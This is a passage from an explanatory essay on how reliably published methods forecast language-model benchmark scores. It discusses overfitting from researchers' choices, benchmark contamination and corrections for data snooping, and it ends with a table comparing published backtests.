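A forecast on a smooth metric also has to be converted back into the score people care about. An average of 0.5 wrong tokens in a five-token answer could mean that half the answers have one error each, for an accuracy of 50%, or that a tenth of the answers are entirely wrong and the rest perfect, for an accuracy of 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a model succeeds only once a steadily rising hidden score passes a threshold. Even with a perfect forecast of the hidden score, a forecaster can't date the first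 success without knowing the threshold, and nobody has observed the threshold for a task that no model has solved.

In a fair test, the forecaster would choose both the metric and the conversion using only the weak models, apply them to every task on the list, and score the resulting forecasts on the original metric.

### Formulas, cutoffs and test items

Researchers have the same freedom at every other step. Wu and Lo, for instance, based their cutoff on a plot that included the stronger models. Ruan and colleagues made their test harder when they changed the cutoff for arithmetic, so a choice made in hindsight doesn't necessarily make the method look better, but readers can judge its effect only if they know about the choice.

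The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Suppose a forecaster tries three formulas, four cutoffs and three metrics, making 36 variants, and that each would pass the test by luck 10% of the time. If the variants were independent, at least one would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.9³⁶ ≈ 98%.

Real variants resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it would still be far above 10%. Reporting only the best of several results has the same effect, even when the forecaster tries a single method. The 0.05% error in the abstract of Hu and colleagues' paper is an example.

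A forecaster can settle most of these choices using only the fit set. They can divide the models into three groups by strength, fit all 36 variants to the weakest group, and compare how well each predicts the middle one. They then test the best variant once on the strongest group. This method needs extra data, which capability backtests rarely have. It also can't compare the variants if the middle group, like the weakest, scores zero.

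Leaving out test items is less of a problem when the decision is based on the weak models' results. For example, OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval problems before GPT-4 existed, so the exclusion leaked nothing about GPT-4. If someone drops an item after the prediction for the strong model has failed on it, the test no longer measures anything useful. Faulty items are a real problem, and it is best to look for them before seeing the held-out scores.

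### A model held out except for two numbers

Some backtests hold out most of the strong model's data but use a little of it to set the forecast. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They measured each model's test loss, which they define as the share of 500 test problems it failed.

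Their main formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log L = −k(N) log X + E(N),

where X is the compute or data used in this training. They fitted a rule for the slope k(N) to models of up to 32 billion parameters and report that it accurately predicted the slope for the 72B model. But the paper's main text gives no rule for the intercept E(N). The slope says how quickly the 72B model's failures will decline, and without the intercept nobody can work out how many problems it will fail.

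An appendix describes a fuller formula, which they found while analysing the results:

L(N, D) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D₀(N))^β).

Here D is the amount of training data, λ(N) is the largest improvement that training can bring to a model of size N, and D₀(N) is the amount of data needed to reach half of that improvement. Tan and colleagues fitted the shared constants to the smaller models. They then set the 72B model's λ and D₀ using its own results, and found that the curve closely matched its training.

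Those two numbers determine how much the model improves and when, which is most of what a forecaster would want to know. They would also have been hard to guess. In separate fits to the first 30% of each model's training, λ rose from 0.07 at 3B to 0.33 at 32B, then fell slightly to 0.31 at 72B. D₀ rose and fell between 3,576 and 5,110 across the smaller models, then reached 5,862 for the largest. A forecaster who reused the 32B value of D₀ for the 72B model would have placed the halfway point far too early.

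The appendix discloses the calibration and concludes only that the shape of the curve remains compatible with the larger model. The result supports this weaker claim. A forecast would require predicting λ and D₀ from the smaller models as well, or waiting for the early part of the 72B run and predicting the rest. Tan and colleagues tried the second approach, and the curves fitted to the first 30% of training closely matched the remainder. Such a forecast is useful once the run has started, but it comes too late to help decide whether to train the model.

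### Leaked answers and better prompts

Knowledge of the outcome can also get into the held-out models. A benchmark published in 2022 can't be in the training data of a 2021 model, but its questions and answers may well be in the data of a 2024 model. If a backtest fits on the 2021 model and predicts the 2024 model, any contamination raises only the scores being predicted.

Benchmark answers in the training data distort a backtest most when the model's true score is near zero. Suppose a model has memorised 10 answers from a benchmark of 200 questions. If it could otherwise solve half the questions, it will score about 52.5%, and hardly anyone will notice. If it could otherwise solve none, it will score 5%, which looks like a first success. A forecast that was too high can then seem more accurate than a correct forecast of zero.

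Little direct evidence shows that contamination has distorted a capability backtest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues noticed that one of their five model families, INCITE, behaved slightly differently from the rest, and speculated that its training data contained benchmark questions. The best protection is to test the held-out models on tasks written after their training data was collected, or on tasks that have stayed private. If only an old benchmark is available, newly written questions of the same kind can show whether the old score is inflated.

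Better prompting causes a similar problem if only the newer models get it. Du and colleagues note that before chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, people thought pretrained models could not solve problems like those in GSM8K. They also note that instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, can improve scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

Giving every model the newest prompt makes the comparison fair but can create another leak. For example, a backtest might simulate a forecaster in early 2021 who has only GPT-3 and smaller models. Scoring those models with chain-of-thought prompting would use a technique that researchers published later, and it may raise some scores above the floor.

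The right set-up depends on the question. To measure what larger models add, a backtest should use the same prompts, tools and number of attempts throughout. If the goal is to predict the best score anyone will achieve next year, the fit set should use only the methods available at the cutoff date, and the held-out set should use the best later methods. The forecast then has to include progress in prompting and tools, which the forecaster must estimate separately.

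### Forecasters that have already read the answer

A language model asked to forecast a past event may already have the outcome in its training data. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that language models, unlike statistical models, can't exclude this knowledge from their forecasts. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with language models, therefore tests them only on events after their training data ends. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in mid-2025, could fairly be tested on the New York mayoral election that November. This leaves a window of only months, because testing on older events would require older, weaker models.

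Letting the model search the web reintroduces the leak. According to FutureSearch, restricting a search engine to pages from before a given date isn't enough, because websites update old articles and the choice of results can reveal what happened. FutureSearch instead saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when it is asked, and later lets the model search only those. A first set of about 150 questions needed about 1.5 million pages. This is one company's account of its own product, but the leaks it describes would affect any backtest that relies on date-restricted search.

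Leakage from training data is a serious problem when language models help make capability forecasts, because the technical writing they learn from includes many AI results. A recent model asked to predict GPT-4's HumanEval score from GPT-3's has almost certainly seen the answer. Asking it only to suggest a formula or a cutoff doesn't help much, since it may suggest one that fits the known result. Researchers who use language models to write their analysis have this problem even if they don't think of the model as a forecaster.

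### Correcting for many tries

Economists and financial researchers have methods for judging the best of many results. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) uses a newsletter scam to show why they are needed. Each week, a swindler tells half of a large group that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct prediction. If the group starts with 1,024 people, after ten weeks one person will have received ten correct predictions in a row.

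White's test asks whether the best of many forecasting methods really beats a simple baseline. For each method k, let f̄ₖ be its average advantage over the baseline across n outcomes. The test statistic is the largest advantage, scaled by the number of outcomes:

V = max over k of √n f̄ₖ.

To find out how large V would be by luck, White draws many new samples from the same outcomes, with replacement, and calculates

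V* = max over k of √n (f̄*ₖ − f̄ₖ),

where f̄*ₖ is the method's advantage in the new sample. Subtracting f̄ₖ removes whatever advantage the method had in the actual data, so V* shows how good the best method would look if none had any skill. The p-value is the share of V* values that exceed V. Because every method faces the same new samples, the test automatically allows for methods that resemble each other.

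White tried all 3,654 ways of choosing three indicators from a list of 29 to predict American stock returns over 758 days. The best combination predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the baseline. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only combination tried, which would normally count as strong evidence. When the test accounted for all 3,654 combinations, the p-value rose to 0.204.

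The set of formulas searched should include those other people tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White took an earlier study of 26 trading rules and used 100 years of daily prices to apply the correction to a much larger set from which such rules might have come. Capability researchers have also tested many of their formulas on the same few sources, such as BIG-Bench and the Pythia models, so a new paper's single attempt may build on dozens of earlier ones.

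Bailey and colleagues test whether choosing the best variant on one part of the data helps on the rest. They arrange the results in a table with one column per variant and one row per period, and cut the rows into an even number of blocks. For every way of choosing half the blocks (12,870 ways with 16 blocks), they find the variant that does best on that half and see how it ranks on the other. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the chosen variant ranks below the median on the other half.

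In one simulated example from finance, prices follow a random walk, so no trading rule can predict them. The best of 8,800 versions of a monthly rule still had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) of 1.27, and a standard test gave less than a 1% chance that its true value was below zero. The probability of overfitting (the chance that the version that did best on part of the data ranks below the median on the rest) was 55%, so choosing the best version worked no better than picking one at random. When a real monthly pattern was added to the prices, the best version had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

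In a capability backtest, the rows could be tasks and the columns could be combinations of formula, metric and cutoff. The procedure would then show whether the winning combination also does well on other tasks, but not whether it predicts stronger models. If the rows were models instead, in many splits the procedure would choose the combination on strong models and test it on weak ones, when the backtest needs the reverse.

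Both corrections need many outcomes and an honest list of what the researchers tried. Snell and colleagues' test used only four benchmarks, and drawing new samples from so few would reveal very little. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding failed variants to removing patients from a drug trial after the drug has failed to help them. In a companion paper, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, they complain that financial analysts rarely report how many variants they tried. Saks (2026) encounters the same problem in *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published book that applies such corrections to AI timelines.

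Registering a forecast avoids most of this leakage if the record leaves nothing to choose later. It has to fix the task list, the grader, the metric, the prompts and tools, the constants in the formula, and the rule for which future models count. It should also include a saved copy of the scores in the fit set, because leaderboard maintainers correct and rerun old results. Ruan and colleagues' published formulas met much of this standard, but existing models could already do the four emergent tasks in their registered test, so registration couldn't remove the effect of selecting solved tasks.

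Someone also has to keep track of the forecasts that failed. Every letter in the newsletter scam contains a genuine prediction sent before the event, and the scam works because each reader sees only one sequence of predictions.

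## How often do published methods pass?

The best-known answer is 39%. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them. For each task, they plotted the models' scores against validation loss, which is pretraining loss measured on text kept out of training. A task counted as predictable if the scores closely followed

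y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are constants. Plotting y against e^(cx) turns this curve into a straight line.

The other 28 tasks fall into five categories. On inverse tasks, scores get worse as the loss improves, and on nonmonotonic tasks, they change direction. On noisy tasks, they improve with a lot of scatter, and on trendless tasks, they show no clear pattern. On breakthrough tasks, scores stay low and then rise quickly, so an S-shaped curve fits them better than the formula above.

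A task's category can change when another team tests it. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies with some of the same training data. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Performance on MMLU improved in both, but with very different amounts of noise.

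The choice of validation text matters too. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different datasets followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. When they measured it on computer code, one dataset seemed to give much better scores than the other at the same loss.

The 39% figure describes how well a formula fits existing scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho didn't hold out any models to test forecasts, though *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate reliably. The share of tasks a forecaster could predict might be higher than 39%, since an S-shaped curve could work on some breakthrough tasks once scores have started to rise, or lower, since a close fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

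### Holding out larger models on many tasks

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of these tests in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using more than 56,000 results on 313 BIG-bench tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. With a random split, it reached an R² above 0.95. Random splits mostly test interpolation, such as predicting a model's score with two examples from its scores with one and three.

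One test in an appendix held out the largest model, PaLM 535B, which has about eight times as many parameters as the next-largest PaLM model. R² fell to 0.15, and the typical error (RMSE) was 27 percentage points. Predicting PaLM 535B's average score for every task would have given an error of about 29 points, so the network had learned little that carried over to the larger model. It did better on the largest GPT-3 model, with an R² of 0.70, but that test left the stronger PaLM in the fit set.

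The same appendix gives a rare measurement of how much a leak can improve predictions. Ye and colleagues used a tenth of PaLM's results to choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training, but did not train on those results. R² on the remaining results rose from 0.15 to 0.57.

They had also removed every task on which all models scored zero, which hides false forecasts of success. In a separate test on unfamiliar combinations of model family and task, some of the network's worst errors were predictions of emergent abilities that the models didn't have.

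A developer can control more of the conditions by training small models specifically for the forecast. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the benchmark accuracy of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion. By the usual estimate, the larger models used about 80 and 200 times as much training compute as the largest small one. The method first predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

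On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within about two percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The largest error was 11 points, on ARC-Challenge. Predicting accuracy from model size and data in a single step gave average errors of more than 30 points for the same models and benchmarks.

Bhagia and colleagues left out BoolQ and Winogrande because their scores were noisy. This did little to improve the result. For the 7B model, the forecasts had a relative error of 2% or less on four of the eight remaining benchmarks, and the count would have been five of ten with the two noisy ones included.

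The exam questions in MMLU show how much the floor matters. In the main test, the researchers didn't show the models a list of answer options. They calculated the loss on each option separately and took the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Small models beat chance in this format, and the forecasts for MMLU were off by only 0.6 and 0.3 points. When the models had to pick from a list of lettered options, the small ones answered at random, so the forecasters had nothing to fit.

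Bhagia and colleagues got around this by using early checkpoints of the two large models, taken after their scores had begun to climb. The forecasts were then within 0.4 points. But they needed checkpoints from as late as halfway through the 7B model's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B model's, so a developer would have had to complete much of the run before making the forecast.

### Noisy benchmarks and different measures

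Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, extended the test of the 13B model to 30 benchmarks. On the 15 individual benchmarks they highlight, the relative error was below 5% on seven and below 10% on eleven. Mathematics and programming were the hardest to predict, with errors of 38.6% on GSM8K and 23.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The small models could barely do some of these tasks, so these forecasts also started from the scores closest to the floor.

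Errors were much smaller when Heineman and colleagues predicted bits per byte, a measure that rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. The error fell to 5.9% on GSM8K and 1.0% on MBPP, and the change helped on 73% of the benchmarks. But on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%. As with other smooth metrics, the forecaster still has to convert bits per byte into a pass rate.

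Some misses come from noise in the held-out score. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of the 1B models, so a forecast could pass or fail a two-point test depending on which checkpoint the researchers used. Across the 30 benchmarks, those with noisier scores tended to have larger forecast errors (correlation of 0.65).

Both teams used the same series of small models to predict the same 13B model, but their errors differ a lot. On MMLU, the relative error was 0.7% for Bhagia and colleagues and 4.3% for Heineman and colleagues. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, Bhagia's team had an error of 2.7% and Heineman's 0.4%. With a tolerance of 2%, each team would have passed one of these benchmarks and failed the other, so calling a benchmark predictable makes little sense without naming the prediction method.

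### Forecasts from the start of a training run

Forecasts can be more accurate if the forecaster waits until the large model has begun training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on the learning curves of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The network uses the first 20% of a new model's training run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%, so its forecasts extend to at most five times the compute already used.

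The average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The curves had the larger error even though the researchers used the new model's true future loss to make those predictions, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. The test runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture.

The network also predicted a range for each score that was meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it 77.6% of the time. This is good calibration, but the test covered only classification tasks. The averages also combine tasks that, after 20% of training, had already begun to improve with tasks that were still at chance.

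*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* extrapolates further, from the first 80,000 steps of one 7B model's training to the end, at 1.4 million steps. The researchers gave the model worked solutions written by a stronger model and measured how well it predicted each token. They used 80 such measures, such as how often the next token was among the model's five best guesses. They chose one measure for each task by fitting curves to the first half of the early checkpoints and checking them on the second half, so the final score played no part in the choice.

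The new method's average error over ten tasks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for an S-shaped curve based on compute, a method the paper takes from Owen (2024). The new method came within two points on five tasks, and each of the older methods did so on two.

A model can follow parts of a solution that it couldn't have written, so measures like these might be useful below the floor, but the ten tasks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. On six harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics, the researchers predicted how the measures would change, but not how many problems the model would solve.

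### Loss is easier to predict

Forecasts of pretraining loss have a much better record. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, studied models that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. They fitted a scaling law to 136 small training runs and predicted the loss of five larger models before training them. The largest used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. All five predictions were within 1% of the actual loss, and the average error was 0.26%.

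The five measured losses ranged only from 0.758 to 0.786, so an error of 1% is less impressive than it sounds. The law still did far better than a forecast of no change. Its formula gives a loss of about 0.84 for the best small model, and using that value as the forecast would have produced errors of about 6–10%. Uslu and colleagues also found that models with lower loss did better on two standard physics tests after fine-tuning, but they didn't predict those scores in advance.

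Small errors in loss can become large errors in accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of their method that used a loss based on all the answer options. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy rose from chance to 83% as that loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65. A 0.6% error in the 13B model's predicted loss became a 2.9% error in accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in loss became a 19.5% error in accuracy.

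Even loss is predictable only if the small models are well trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They varied the training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best results at each size. With four combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted the larger model's loss accurately only with 256.

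Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, so poor tuning distorts the smaller models' results most. A backtest can therefore fail because the developer tuned those models badly, even if the formula is right. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also found that laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs per size gave similar predictions near the data but diverged when extrapolated much further.

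### The tests side by side

The table lists the main published tests of capability forecasts, followed by the two tests of loss forecasts. "Yes" in the sixth column means the forecasters settled their method before the outcomes existed.

| Test | Fit set and held-out set | Tasks | Distance ahead | Every fitted model at the floor? | Choices fixed beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
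| PassUntil | Six smaller models; one larger | 3 | 2.5× compute | No, rare successes | No | Errors of 0.05–19% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast | Small models; GPT-4 | 1 benchmark | At least 1,000× compute | No | Yes | Mostly accurate, no error figures |
| Pythia pass rates | Smaller models; the largest | 2 | About 100× compute | No | No | About 10% error in −ln(pass@k) on GSM8K |
| Emergence law (fine-tuning) | 3B checkpoints; 7B and 13B models | 4 | 1.9–4.3× compute | Nearly | No | 4 of 4 within 0.1 nats |
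| Wu and Lo | Models below the emergence point; models above it | 3 | Varies | Yes | No, cutoff set by eye | Rise captured on all 3 |
| Observational laws | 47 weaker models; 30 stronger | 4 | Up to 75× compute on two tasks | No | No | Beat compute in 7 of 8 sweeps |
| Observational laws, later check | Same fit; 20 newer models | 5 | 4 months | No | Yes | Accurate on 4, mixed on GSM8K |
| Kearns | Worst 80% of models; best 20% | 19 | Split by score | No | No | Beat model size on all 19 |
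| Prescriptive scaling | One period; the next | 6 | Months | No | No | Upper boundary mostly held on 4 |
| Release-date backtest | Earlier models; later frontier models | 6 | Months | No | No | 8.2-point error, no clear gain over "no change" |
| Release-date forecasts for January 2026 | Earlier agents; later agents | 3 | About a year | No | Yes | 6 points too high, 16 too low, and a year late |
| Howe's precursor | 15 tiny models; 20 new ones | 1 | New training runs | No | Yes | 19 of 20 intervals correct |
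| Ye and colleagues | Other models; PaLM 535B | Up to 313 | About 8× parameters | No | No | R² of 0.15 |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 16 small models; 7B and 13B | 8 | 80–200× compute | No | No | 4 of 8 within about 2 points |
| Heineman and colleagues | Small models; 13B | 30 | About 200× compute | Nearly, on some | No | 7 of 15 highlighted within 5% |
| Hu, Pan and colleagues | First 20% of a run; the rest | 66 | Up to 5× compute | Not reported | No | Average error of 2.0 points |
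| Proxy metrics | Early checkpoints; the final one | 10 | 18× compute | No | No, but measure chosen on fit set | 5 of 10 within 2 points |
| Loss: Uslu and colleagues | 136 small runs; 5 larger models | Loss only | Up to 113× compute | Not applicable | Yes | 5 of 5 within 1% |
| Loss: Lourie, Cho and colleagues | 4M to 34M models; 268M | Loss only | 8× parameters | Not applicable | No | Accurate with 256 settings per size |

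A strict test of predicting first successes would fit only models that score at the floor, set choices in advance, and cover several tasks. None of the 17 capability tests in the table meets all three conditions, so the success rate under this standard is unknown rather than zero.

Wu and Lo meet all but the second condition, and Snell and colleagues come close to meeting the first. In all four capability tests with choices fixed in advance, the fit set included successes. Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are closer to a strict test, since Cotra made them in advance and several concern things AI had not yet done. But they rest on one person's judgement, so they can't show whether a fitted method works.

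### Why there is no overall pass rate

A total of the results column would have no clear meaning, because some entries are counts of tasks and others are counts of models or forecast intervals. Kearns's 19 out of 19 means that one method beat another on every task, but the worst of those forecasts were still poor.

The pass rate also depends on the error allowed. For Bhagia and colleagues' 7B model, two of the eight forecasts were within one percentage point, four within two points, five within five points and seven within ten, so the pass rate ranges from 25% to 88%. If the limit is a relative error, the number of points allowed varies with the score, and 5% is 4 points on a score of 80% but only 0.1 points on a score of 2%.

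Many of the tests also share data. Bhagia and colleagues and Heineman and colleagues predicted the same 13B model, and many papers use the same benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Ten successes on HellaSwag are much weaker evidence than successes on ten unrelated tasks. The tests often leave out the hardest tasks, as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 did.

Methods that fail probably go unpublished too, which would make the published successes look more impressive than they are, as in the newsletter scam. No one appears to have counted the unpublished capability backtests.

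Some failures are published, but they can be easy to overlook. The abstract of Ye and colleagues' paper reports the R² above 0.95 from the random split, but the 0.15 for PaLM appears only in the appendix. A reader who collected results from abstracts would count that paper as a success.
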